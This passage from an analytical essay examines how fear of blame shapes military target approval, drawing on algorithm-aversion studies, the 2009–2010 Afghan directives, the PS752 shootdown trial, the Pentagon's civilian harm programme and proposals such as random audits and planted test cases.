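The aversion figure may also be too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials, and the analysis contains 516, so probably few of the trials in which the AI agreed were excluded. If those trials remained, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would have counted as rejecting correct advice. This does not affect the finding that cadets resisted bad advice better than the public.

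The task differs from target review in other ways. The cadets volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a tiny amount of course credit, and nobody would die or lose a post over a wrong answer. They also committed to an identification before seeing the advice, as did the radiologist with two readings. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

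Participants deferred much more in a simulation of decisions to kill. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people had to tell enemies from civilians in images that left them uncertain. An AI agent then disagreed with some of their answers at random. In most of those cases, participants reversed both the identification and the decision about whether to kill, and their accuracy fell sharply. They were not officer cadets, which may explain part of the contrast with West Point. They also had less chance to verify the answer, while the main West Point results come from rounds in which everyone could verify it. Military training may protect reviewers less when the evidence is poor, as it often is for a target on a list.

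In practice, professionals often distrust the software they work with. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a 2026 survey of 65 radiologists who used AI to look for brain bleeds, the condition in the mock lawsuits. About half trusted the software when it agreed with them, but only two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than a fifth thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Mock jurors punish radiologists for dismissing the kind of warning that most of those surveyed did not trust.

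Bail judges also override algorithms frequently. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Some blame for overruling a machine may therefore be deserved. Whether this applies to targeting depends on how accurate the nominations are. That is harder to measure than in bail cases, because a court can count how many released defendants reoffend, while the military often does not know whom it killed in a strike.

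Algorithm aversion is evidence that people do not accept whatever a machine proposes. Blame could still affect their decisions, because a reviewer can distrust a nomination and approve it to stay out of trouble. Trust in the software and fear of blame would be easiest to tell apart in a unit whose reviewers privately doubted the software. If they still approved nearly everything, trust could not be the reason, but fear of blame or a commander's impatience could be.

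## When civilian deaths became costly: Afghanistan, 2009–2010, and Flight PS752

If people strike too readily because they face little blame for killing civilians, more blame should make them more careful, but it might also make them hesitate when an attack is real. Two episodes are close to tests of this outside the laboratory. In Afghanistan in 2009 and 2010, American generals told their troops that killing civilians could lose the war, and one of them reprimanded officers for a mistaken strike. In Iran, a military court sentenced ten men to prison for shooting down an airliner in 2020.

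### What the Afghan directives changed

In 2007 and 2008, commanders of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, tried to reduce civilian deaths by issuing tactical directives, which are orders on how troops may use force. Yet 2008 was the coalition's worst year of the war for civilians, with 828 deaths, according to War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*. In May 2009 an air raid on the village of Garani killed at least 26 more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009) reported that Central Command judged the raid lawful but recommended tactics that put avoiding civilian casualties first unless troops faced a direct or imminent threat.

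General Stanley McChrystal took command in June 2009 and issued a stricter directive on 2 July. It prohibited air strikes and artillery fire on residential compounds except in self-defence or under a few prescribed conditions. The Los Angeles Times (2009) described the aim as reserving air support for units in imminent danger of being overrun. McChrystal acknowledged in the directive that this careful use of force "entails risk to our troops", but argued that alienating the population was riskier. Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, trace how this approach became known as "courageous restraint". Nick Carter, a British general, proposed a medal for soldiers who held their fire, but the idea won little support.

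The directive ordered a higher approval threshold, regardless of soldiers' private incentives. It probably also raised *W*, the personal penalty for approving a wrong target, because an officer who bombed a house now had to explain it to a general who had made reducing civilian deaths his priority. In the invented example, with *M* at 1.5, tripling *W* from 1 to 3 raises the threshold from 0.40 to 0.67. The reviewer now also rejects targets that seem between 40% and 67% likely to be genuine, which spares many civilians but also many real attackers.

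General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010 and found that some subordinate commanders had added their own restrictions. Strike requests went through extra layers of approval while the chance to strike passed. That summer Petraeus issued a new directive that put more emphasis on self-defence. In the text that CENTCOM released, he forbade subordinates to restrict his guidance further without his approval. He also tightened a requirement for firing. According to DVIDS, commanders now had to be able to affirm beforehand that they would not harm civilians, unless coalition or Afghan troops were at risk.

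McChrystal had not told those subordinates to be stricter than he was, and they may have misread him. But an officer who adds a layer of approval also gains someone to share the blame with, so officers who had begun to worry about blame for a wrongful strike would be expected to add one.

### Reprimands after the Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, more than seven months into McChrystal's directive, coalition aircraft attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province. The attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12. The commander of a special forces team operating nearby believed the vehicles held insurgents moving round his flank. He let the situation develop for several hours before the attack, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

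Waiting did not help him, because the people watching the convoy gave him bad information. The investigator found that a Predator drone crew in Nevada had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Command posts in Afghanistan failed to supply the analysis that could have corrected the crew.

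McChrystal's restrictions on bombing houses did little to protect people in cars whom everyone mistook for attackers. Larry Lewis, later a Pentagon adviser, studied civilian deaths in Afghanistan for the Joint Staff. His summary, Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), names misidentification as the main cause of those deaths. It often happened when troops fired in self-defence at people who seemed to show hostile intent. Every version of the directive kept the exception that covered such cases.

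McChrystal reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level. The reprimands could go on their permanent records after the officers had a chance to respond. He also admonished two junior officers in letters that would stay in their local files, and asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew. The Associated Press's *Drone crew from Creech Air Force Base blamed for Afghan civilian deaths* called the four reprimands career-damaging.

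That same spring, the Army reprimanded three officers over the missed threat at Wanat, then annulled the letters in June. For a few weeks at most, similar penalties for missed threats and mistaken strikes were in force at the same time. The military does sometimes punish mistaken strikes, as it did after Uruzgan and, five years later, Kunduz.

The reprimands may partly reflect pressure from the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, who had been protesting publicly about civilian deaths since 2005 and whose support the coalition needed. McChrystal apologised to the Afghan people, met Karzai straight after the strike, and briefed him on the findings before releasing them. Civilians killed in Syria a few years later had no comparable coalition ally to protest on their behalf.

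### Fewer deaths from the air

The coalition killed far fewer civilians from the air after 2009, even though its aircraft attacked more often at first. Kolenda, Reid and colleagues (2016), in *The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm*, give these figures:

| Year | Flights that released a weapon | Civilian deaths from air operations | Flights per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 5.7 |
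| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 14.7 |
| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 14.3 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 15.7 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 11.9 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 10.9 |

The number of attacking flights for each civilian death more than doubled in a year, so people had evidently improved their choice of targets, weapons or timing. Calling for fewer strikes of the same kind would have left each strike as deadly as before. Troops may also have held back from calling for strikes, since American troop numbers roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, while attacking flights rose by only 23% from 2009 to 2010.

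Felter and Shapiro adjust for the amount of fighting by measuring civilian casualties per combat incident. Coalition forces killed or wounded about 0.04 civilians per incident before the directive and about 0.02 afterwards. Insurgents killed or wounded about 0.15 throughout. These figures cover only January 2009 to January 2010, and there is no comparison group of troops who were not bound by the directive.

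The timing is also a problem, because Felter and Shapiro date the drop to late May 2009, about three weeks before McChrystal took command and five weeks before he signed the directive. Their four-week smoothing blurs the date, but probably not by that much. The outcry over Garani may have made officers more careful before the rules changed. The raid also inflated the earlier rate, so part of the drop may be a return to normal after an unusually bad month.

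Punishment cannot explain the first improvement either, because the Uruzgan reprimands came a year after it began. McChrystal had held meetings with soldiers across the coalition, his staff had added civilian casualties to the morning briefings, and units at home had changed their training. Kolenda and colleagues consider leadership, training and the analysis of past incidents more important than the wording of the directives. Soldiers who paid attention to these changes might have feared McChrystal's displeasure, but they might equally have learned to tell civilians from attackers.

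The best-known official study, by Lewis and the Harvard scholar Sarah Sewall, appeared in 2010. The Nation (2013) reported that it found the directives "less than ideally effective". In a later summary, Lewis called the effort a "win-win", with no apparent harm to the mission and no apparent rise in coalition losses. Both descriptions may be fair, because Lewis considers the orders of 2007 and 2008 failures and attributes the later improvement to the combination of better guidance and training. He also writes that reliable counts of civilian casualties began only in 2009. This leaves no good baseline, and the summary gives no figures for coalition losses.

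These researchers all had ties to the military. Christopher Kolenda had helped draft McChrystal's guidance, Joseph Felter had led the coalition's counterinsurgency advisory team, and Lewis worked for the Joint Staff. But the United Nations kept its own count, which also fell steeply.

In 2017, by contrast, the Trump administration relaxed the rules for air strikes. Civilian deaths from international air strikes in Afghanistan rose by about 330% between 2016 and 2019, according to a Brown University study described in The Diplomat's *With Relaxed Restrictions, More Civilians Died in Air Strikes in Afghanistan* (2020). *US Slams New Study on Afghan Civilian Casualties* (Gul, 2020) reports that the US military called the study one-sided, disputed its data and objected that it left out civilians killed by the Taliban. The last objection has no bearing on whether American strikes became deadlier.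 A better objection would be that the 330% figure does not separate the effect of more strikes from the effect of more mistakes.

### The case that restraint cost soldiers' lives

Many of the soldiers who had to carry out the directives hated them. Felter and Shapiro support the policy but record the complaints at length. A senior British non-commissioned officer in Sangin, one of the most violent districts, agreed that the coalition had been killing too many civilians, but said of his own men, "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back."

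In another case, a platoon of US Army Rangers came under fire from a two-storey compound, and one Ranger was badly wounded. Grenades and anti-tank rounds did not penetrate the thick walls. The platoon asked for a Hellfire missile from a helicopter overhead, but a superior refused and told them to withdraw. The directive's written exception for self-defence seems to cover a unit under fire, so the superior either was stricter than the directive required or thought withdrawing was enough to protect the platoon.

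A Ranger commander who served there in 2010 explained why his men complied: "We did not want to be responsible for shutting down the Task Force." This is some of the most direct testimony from any of these cases to support the assumption that fear of blame changes what people do. But the Rangers feared blame for killing civilians, and that fear made them more cautious. They also seem to have worried more about trouble for their unit than about their own records.

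Soldiers had some reason to think that being careful would not protect them from blame. During a raid in Ghazni province in 2010, Rangers fired at a gunman, and the bullets passed through him and hit a woman the Rangers could not see. The unit's own inquiry supported their account, but investigators from the Afghan president's office concluded that no Taliban had been there and that nobody had provoked the soldiers. Felter and Shapiro believe the Rangers. If investigators may blame soldiers who did nothing wrong, being careful protects soldiers much less than not firing at all. Harsher penalties for wrongful strikes would then make them hesitate more without making them much more accurate.

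Retired officers and politicians took up the complaint. Thomas McInerney, a retired Air Force general, said that the United States had "handcuffed our troops in combat needlessly". David Deptula, another retired Air Force general, told Kolenda's team that in 2001 a commander had passed up a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, out of "a legal fear of collateral damage". That was eight years before McChrystal's directive, so the directive was evidently not the only source of such caution. Senators questioned Petraeus about the restrictions at his confirmation hearing, and in 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth made a similar complaint about "stupid rules of engagement".

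The political scientist Lorenzo Zambernardi (2010) turned the objection into a theory. A counterinsurgent wants to protect its own troops, tell civilians from fighters, and kill insurgents, and he argues that it can achieve any two of these but never all three. On this view, the coalition could not have spared civilians without losing more soldiers or leaving more insurgents alive, so "win-win" must be wrong. The argument assumes that a force is already using its weapons and information about as well as it can. If better training lets soldiers identify people more accurately, they can improve on one aim without giving up another, at least for a while.

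Critics most often cited the battle of Ganjgal. On 8 September 2009, insurgents ambushed American troops and the Afghan border forces they were mentoring near that village, close to the Pakistani border. The Americans repeatedly requested supporting fire over two hours but did not get it. Five American service members, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died. Members of the patrol believed that officers had denied the support partly because of the new rules.

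The Army's investigation of the Ganjgal ambush mainly blamed poor planning, weak leadership in the command post and confused reports. Planners had given the air support to an operation with higher priority, and when the ambush began, the officers in the command post did not grasp the situation or reassign the aircraft. Kolenda and colleagues take this as clear proof that the rules were not responsible. That is slightly too strong, since an officer's fear of hitting a village can look like confusion, and the Army had no wish to blame its own commander's orders. But fear of an inquiry cannot explain why the aircraft were committed elsewhere before the fighting began. Ganjgal is therefore weak evidence for the critics, although soldiers who believed the critics' account would still have acted on it.

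Casualty figures do not settle whether the restrictions put American soldiers at greater risk. Deaths in ground fighting per deployed American soldier rose by 19% between 2006 and 2010, then fell by 22% by 2012, to 7% below the 2006 rate. Kolenda and colleagues emphasise the lower final rate and attribute the peak to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. A critic could point out that the peak came in the year when restrictions were tightest and that the rate fell after Petraeus removed the extra restrictions.

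Improvised bombs and suicide attacks caused 60% of American deaths from hostile action in 2010. An air strike cannot save a soldier who steps on a buried bomb, so most of that year's deaths from hostile action were not directly connected to refusals of air support. Critics could reply that freer use of air power against the people who planted the bombs would have prevented some of these deaths.

Restraint may also have saved soldiers. According to PRI (2010), *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) examined 25,000 clashes and found that each incident in which civilians were killed or hurt led on average to six more clashes with insurgents. Civilians are more likely to die where fighting is already getting worse, which could account for part of the pattern. Even if the effect is real, the platoon that goes without its missile bears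 the risk now, while the benefit goes to some other patrol weeks later.

Felter and Shapiro concede that the limits on firepower also protected the Taliban, and that this probably contributed to a large rise in total civilian deaths that year, most of which the Taliban caused. Supporters of restraint seldom mention that caution about wrongful strikes can also lead to civilian deaths, because attackers who survive can strike again.

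The critics have shown that fear of getting in trouble made some units hold fire and that commanders lost chances to strike, but not that more Americans died as a result. Felter and Shapiro drew on interviews. A survey asking a broad sample of soldiers how often they had held fire for fear of an inquiry would be more informative than either side's anecdotes.

### The near-certainty standard for drone strikes

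President Obama's administration went further for strikes outside recognised war zones. Guidance from May 2013 allowed officials to approve a strike only with near certainty that it would not kill or injure civilians. If near certainty means 95%, the official should act as if *W* were nineteen times *M*, although the standard also protects bystanders, whom the formula leaves out. An official who approved a doubtful strike now broke a presidential rule, and one who turned it down could cite that rule if the target later attacked.

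The measurable results were disappointing. Kolenda and colleagues found that in Yemen, where the guidance applied, reported civilian casualties per operation rose by 5% in 2013–2014. By 2016 the United States had carried out more than 120 strikes there without publicly acknowledging any civilian casualties, although independent groups had documented credible cases of civilian harm. A strict rule adds little to *W* if the government never acknowledges violations.

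In Pakistan, where the guidance did not apply, estimated civilian deaths per strike fell from five in 2009–2011 to one in 2012 and to less than one from 2013. Kolenda and colleagues tentatively attribute this decline to stricter targeting rules and fewer "signature strikes", in which operators attack unidentified people because their behaviour looks suspicious. Most of the decline came before May 2013.

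### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, Iranian forces shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just fired missiles at a base in Iraq used by American troops, and its air defences were on high alert for a counterattack, according to Trends MENA. The commander of a Tor M-1, a mobile anti-aircraft missile system, fired twice at the airliner. The crew of the USS Vincennes had made nearly the same error when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and the US Navy punished nobody for it.

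Iranian officials denied responsibility for three days before admitting a mistake. A trial opened in 2021, and the court gave its verdict in April 2023 after 20 hearings. It sentenced the missile commander to 13 years in prison, of which he must serve 10, and nine other members of the armed forces to between one and three years, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). No American or Israeli officer received a comparable sentence for any of the mistaken strikes described earlier.

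The court accepted that the commander had made an honest mistake, firing in the "misplaced belief" that he was facing an enemy, as quoted in *Iran Sentences 10 Military Members To Prison In 2020 Downing*. An American defence lawyer would have built the case on that belief. But the court also found that he had fired "contrary to orders" and without authorisation, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran court jails 10 troops over 2020 Ukraine jet downing* (2023). The authorities could therefore punish a breach of the rules without finding fault with the rules themselves, as they could after the World Central Kitchen strike.

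Iran had political reasons to hold a trial. Most of the dead were Iranians or Canadians, many of them citizens of both countries, so the military could not dismiss them as strangers. After three days of official denials, Iranians protested in the streets. Eleven Ukrainians also died, and the governments of Ukraine and Canada kept up pressure from abroad. Doubts about who had died ended many American inquiries, but the airliner's flight and passenger list were on record. It is impossible to say which of these factors mattered most.

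In the Kunduz, World Central Kitchen, Uruzgan and Tehran cases, penalties followed when the dead had an influential advocate. The expected penalty for a wrongful strike therefore depends partly on who the victims are. A reviewer looking at an unnamed house in a poor district has little reason to expect that a president or foreign ministry would advocate for the people inside, so even a ten-year sentence in another case may do little to raise that reviewer's *W*.

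Families of the victims called the verdict a "sham ruling", Yeung and Hallam reported in *Iranian commander sentenced to 13 years for shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane*. The authorities did not publish the defendants' names, and Human Rights Watch described the trial as "lacking any transparency". The court convicted no senior officials, and relatives still want to know which senior officers gave the order to fire, Iran International's *Iran Sentences 10 Low Ranking Personnel Over Downing Of Ukrainian Airliner* (2023) reported. Iran offered each family $150,000, according to DW's *Iran jails 10 troops for downing Ukrainian airliner* (2023). Hamed Esmaeilion, an activist in Canada who lost his family on the flight, called the proceedings a show trial and accused Iran of shooting the plane down deliberately, Sinar Daily reported.

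The lesson for other air-defence crews depends on whose account they believe. The court imprisoned the commander for firing without permission, which gives operators who accept its finding a reason to wait for orders. But if the order came from above, as the families say, he was imprisoned for obeying it, and waiting for orders offers no protection. Either way, the senior officers who ran the air defences that night went unpunished, so they had little more reason than before to make sure that a nervous crew could tell an airliner from a missile.

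## Proposals to balance the two kinds of blame

McChrystal's directives in Afghanistan depended on one general's priorities, and his successor could rewrite them. In 2022 the Pentagon began a more permanent programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. It changed how the military looks for civilian deaths but did little about who is held accountable for them. Several other proposals would more directly change the penalties that reviewers face or how they judge a target.

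### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a civilian harm mitigation programme after the Kabul drone strike and the New York Times investigation of strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) lists 133 actions under eleven objectives, to be carried out over four years. The department then issued a standing order, *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023). According to ProPublica, around 200 people worked on the programme, about 30 of them at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon.

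The 2023 order dealt with many of the faults in the older casualty files. Units that took part in a strike could no longer assess it, as they had at Tokhar and Baghuz. If a report of deaths lacked a location, assessors had to try to get one, and they had to search the strike logs over a wide enough area and period. They no longer needed imagery to conclude that civilians had probably died. But a commander or the commander's delegate still approved each assessment, so the assessors were not independent of the headquarters above the strike team.

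The programme barely addressed individual accountability. Officials promised in the action plan's introduction to get better at identifying cases where "institutional or individual accountability may be appropriate". Under one of the 133 actions, commands were to issue guidance on the range of possible accountability measures. The 2023 order requires assessors to report suspected crimes, but a finding of civilian harm does not in itself indicate misconduct. None of the eleven objectives concerns what happens to someone who rejects a target that later attacks. The programme therefore left *M*, the penalty for a wrong rejection, unchanged. It could have raised *W*, the penalty for a wrong approval, only indirectly, by exposing more wrongful strikes.

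The plan would have affected reviewers mainly through *p*, their estimate of whether a target is genuine. New teams were to map where civilians lived and worked, and "red teams" were to argue against the prevailing view of a target. The plan also came close to giving the military a common approval threshold. One action required the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, to standardise the words that officers use for levels of certainty. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Joint Staff had standardised the words but not how certain an officer must be before striking. The Joint Staff replied that the action had never required the latter. Two headquarters could therefore agree that an identification was "likely" and still disagree about whether that was certain enough to strike.

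### Cuts to staff and a dispute about the law

The programme had some problems before the second Trump administration cut it. At least fourteen parts of the department struggled to hire qualified people, and early users found the planned casualty database unusable. The senior committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Still, in February 2025 the DoD Inspector General judged seven objectives mostly complete and four partly complete.

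That month the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing or shrinking the Center of Excellence. The Army also wanted to abolish the action plan and the 2023 order. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the department acted as if he had. The senior committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the database, and staff left or moved to other jobs. By the September 2025 deadline, the department had not fully completed any objective.

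Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone. Central Command cut its team from ten people to one, then refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report Revealing Violations* reports that the Center of Excellence shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. Congress provided $11.6 million for the work in 2026, less than the $72.8 million the Pentagon had estimated it needed. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the department also developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Automation bias, or too much trust in such a tool, could affect the review of a strike as well as its approval.

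Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian casualty policy and to run the Center of Excellence, though the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the requirement to run the center. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department was complying with both requirements because it had named a responsible official and the center had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee compliance with the policy and that the center has specific tasks to perform. The inspector general's reading seems better, because under Colby's the department could satisfy the law by filling positions without doing the work.

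*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported in August that a backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the programme. A month later, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting on civilian protection held by a group it had co-founded (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*). Among other countries, the Netherlands made clear progress in 2025, while Britain has no system for tracking or investigating civilian harm, according to Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments*.

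### The 2026 casualty report

In August 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, sent Congress its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. The report counts 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in 2025, all in three air strikes on Yemen in April. The Pentagon had counted two killed and two injured for 2024, according to Singh and Ali (2026).

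Outside counts of civilians killed in the Yemen campaign are higher than Central Command's. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), and Airwars counted at least 224, according to Middle East Eye (2025). Central Command may narrow the gap, since it was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026. It had finished assessing three in the nine months after the last acknowledged strike, and at that pace the other 15 would take almost four years.

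The department's figures for a strike near Saada conflict. The table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, but the text beneath it reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because the total of 153 depends on it and an official gave The Intercept the same death toll for a strike on a migrant detention centre.

The widest disagreement is over American attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The department counts no civilian deaths from them, while The Intercept counts more than 120 in 2025. The administration calls the people on board "narcoterrorists", and the department excludes from its count anyone it considers to have lost civilian protection by taking part in hostilities. More thorough assessments of who died would not settle the disagreement, because it depends on whether drug smuggling, even if proved, makes someone a combatant.

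The published count lists no cause for any of the three Yemen strikes and no disciplinary action. Readers cannot tell whether reviewers misjudged a target, as seems likely at the detention centre, or accepted the deaths in advance, as may have happened at the fuel port of Ras Isa. Officers would learn from it how many people died, but not what consequences a person faces for wrongly approving a strike.

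The backlog from Iran will be larger. In May 2026 a senator asked Admiral Cooper whether Central Command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on hospitals and schools there. He said it had not, Just Security reports. Five days later he told another committee that he and his team had spent the weekend reviewing the reports, and that only the one about the Minab school matched an American strike. A weekend seems too short to review some 40 reports, given that three others took nine months.

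### Changing the penalties

Six proposals could change a reviewer's decisions through *W*, *M*, *p* or *R*, the penalty for any rejection.

| Proposal | Part of the formula it would mainly change | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators | *W*, if their findings can lead to discipline | Israel's fact-finding mechanism |
| Confidential error reporting | *W* and *M* | Safety reports by pilots |
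| State liability without fault | *R*, through commanders' budgets | Voluntary condolence payments |
| Audits of approvals | *W* | Checks of casualty paperwork |
| A judgement before the machine's flag | *p* and *M* | Red teams |
| Test cases | *p* and *W* | Fake weapons in airport X-rays |

Human rights groups have long wanted people outside the chain of command to investigate strikes. Air-accident boards offer one model, since they look for causes and leave blame to others. After an American military aircraft crashes, a safety board takes statements that commanders cannot use for discipline, while a separate legal investigation can lead to penalties. In the action plan, the Department of Defense named such safety investigations as a model for its civilian harm assessments.

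Israel has come closest to using an accident board for air strikes, but its fact-finding mechanism has assessed only about a tenth of the Gaza incidents referred to it early in the war, so independence and privileged testimony do not guarantee speed. An accident board would take little of strike teams' time before an attack, but afterwards its investigators would need video and logs that commanders can withhold as secret. A board that examined only wrongful strikes would also leave the Army to judge its own failures, as it did at Port Shuaiba. Investigators who examined both kinds of error would at least have to apply the same idea of a reasonable mistake to each.

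Civil aviation has long used confidential reporting. In the United States, NASA collects reports from pilots and removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, but the scheme excludes accidents and crimes. The US Air Force runs a similar program for flight safety. No military is publicly known to offer confidential reporting to people who review targets, although Mahanty's proposal for routine, less threatening inquiries has much the same purpose.

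Such a scheme would lower both *W* and *M*. Like Hegseth's promise to forgive mistakes, it would make reviewers less careful unless commanders also stopped holding rejections against them.

Filing a report might take a reviewer 15 minutes, but keeping it anonymous would be harder because a strike cell is small enough for colleagues to guess who wrote it. Many reviewers would also have nothing to report, since nobody tells them when a target turns out to have been a family. The most useful reports would probably concern near misses, such as a house removed from the target list an hour before the strike.

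The third proposal comes from *War Torts*, a 2022 article by Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who blamed the Pentagon rather than AI for Minab. It would have states pay for the civilian harm they cause in war, whether or not they broke the law. No military has accepted such a duty. American commanders may choose to offer condolence payments, but the Department of War judged them inappropriate for all three Yemen strikes. According to ProPublica, the US military offered $6,000 to families of those killed in the Kunduz hospital strike.

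Liability would not change what happens to an individual reviewer, but it might make commanders less impatient if the money came out of their own budgets. The payments would have to be large. At the $150,000 per victim that Iran offered after Flight PS752, the 153 deaths in Yemen would cost about $23 million, less than a third of the $72.8 million estimate for the civilian harm programme. If that estimate is for one year, and the programme halved the number of deaths, payments would have to reach about $950,000 per death for the programme to pay for itself. Liability could also give governments another reason not to admit deaths, so it would work better if someone outside the government counted them.

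Auditing a random sample of strike approvals would raise *W* because the sample would include strikes that nobody has questioned. The better records that the Asser Institute wants for AI targeting systems would make such audits possible. The inspector general recommended something similar in 2021, advising two task forces to recheck their civilian casualty files, but that was a check of paperwork after reported harm. No military is publicly known to sample its approvals at random.

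Auditing a random 5% of the 13,000 targets struck in the first month of the Iran war would take one analyst about eight weeks, at half an hour for each of the 650 files. But an auditor who saw only the file on the Minab school would have passed it, so auditors would also need new imagery and public maps. They would have to audit a random sample of rejected targets too, or *M* could grow faster than *W*.

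### Changing how reviewers judge a target

Mock jurors placed almost no extra blame on radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's flag. The same order would suit targeting, with a reviewer recording a judgement from the raw intelligence before seeing the software's score. This should make *p* less dependent on the software, and it might lower *M* by giving the reviewer a defence if a rejected target later attacked.

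No military is publicly known to require this. The nearest practice is the red team, which resembles the dissenter General Said proposed after the Kabul strike. The DoD Inspector General reports that the Army reopened its red team school in 2023, but the Army later dropped the training for lack of money. A red team has a harder job than a first reader because it must persuade people who have already made up their minds.

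Reviewers would have time for a separate five-minute first look at each target on a list compiled over years, but perhaps not at a moving car. Radiologists also see scans of many healthy people, whereas a site may reach a target reviewer only because software nominated it. Its presence in the queue would then already mark it as suspect, so hiding the score would help little unless the queue also included places the software had not nominated.

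A military could use test cases to measure how often reviewers wrongly approve strikes. It would insert known schools, clinics and workshops, some with old military labels, among the proposed targets. Airports measure the opposite error with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to find out how often screeners miss them. Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies, argues that agencies should have to show that their oversight works before relying on it. Test cases are a direct way to do that. No published account describes a military using them for this purpose during a war.

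If a headquarters added 50 test cases that should be rejected to every 1,000 nominations, reviewers would have 5% more work. If they approved ten of the 50, the measured rate of false approvals would be 20%, and the true rate would probably be between 11% and 33%. That range is too wide for ranking individuals, but the tests would quickly expose a unit that approved nearly everything. Reviewers would also have a reason to check nominations more carefully if they knew the results would include their false approvals, even if none of their strikes were ever investigated.

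The worst danger of testing reviewers with planted cases is that one could end up on the real target list. An airport screener who misses a fake gun in a test harms nobody, but a school marked as a target for a test could be attacked. To prevent this, the tests would have to run on a separate copy of the system, which reviewers might learn to recognise. The tests would also need to include known military targets and count wrong rejections, because if every test case were a civilian site, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

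Congress could require some of these measures. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes steps in the Senate to regulate military AI but finds important gaps in the protection of civilians.

### Punishment or learning

People who want better protection for civilians disagree about how to treat those who make mistakes. Some want more punishment for wrongful strikes. Human Rights Watch has repeatedly objected when the Pentagon ruled out criminal charges, and Wes Bryant, a former adviser at the Center of Excellence, told ProPublica, "There's zero accountability." They argue that those who approve wrongful strikes usually face few consequences. More than 1,300 casualty assessments recorded no discipline, and the same errors kept recurring.

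Others want less punishment for honest errors of either kind, so that people inside the forces keep making the kind of reports that prompted most of the investigations in Mahanty's study. Supporters can also point out that penalizing reviewers would not have corrected the database entry for the Minab school.

A third position can sound like the second because it also favours forgiving mistakes. Some critics of the civilian harm programme argued that extra oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders. Hegseth likewise said that mistakes should not define a career, but his department also lost most of the staff whose job was to find and study mistakes. Aviation regulators spare pilots punishment in exchange for information about errors. A military that forgives errors but stops collecting information about them keeps only the part of this exchange that benefits the people who made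 the errors.

The value of sharing warnings is the lesson from aviation that best carries over to the military. In 1974 an airliner hit a ridge near Washington, killing everyone aboard. Some weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided crashing on the same approach, and that airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The disaster helped persuade the government to create the NASA scheme. Similarly, the analyst who noted in 2019 that the Minab school had separated from the naval base recorded the danger where the people who later needed the warning could not see it.

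The case for not punishing people who have already killed someone carries over less well from aviation. The NASA scheme excludes accidents, so its success is not evidence that immunity after a fatal error makes anyone safer. Pilots usually die in the crashes they cause, which gives them a motive to be careful that reviewers lack. Crashes are also hard to hide, and investigators can identify the victims from a passenger list. In Mosul and Raqqa, officers often closed a case without learning whether anyone had died.

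Medicine is a closer comparison in some ways, because the doctor survives the mistake and the patient suffers. American law protects many of the safety reports that hospitals collect but leaves the patient's own records open to the courts, so hospitals can study errors and patients can still sue. After the University of Michigan's hospitals began to admit errors and offer compensation, new malpractice claims fell by about a third, although claims were also falling elsewhere in the state. Admitting errors evidently need not ruin an institution, but doctors who are spared internal discipline can still face lawsuits and licensing boards. Foreign families can rarely sue over an American air strike, so if commanders stop punishing reviewers, the reviewers may face no penalty at all.

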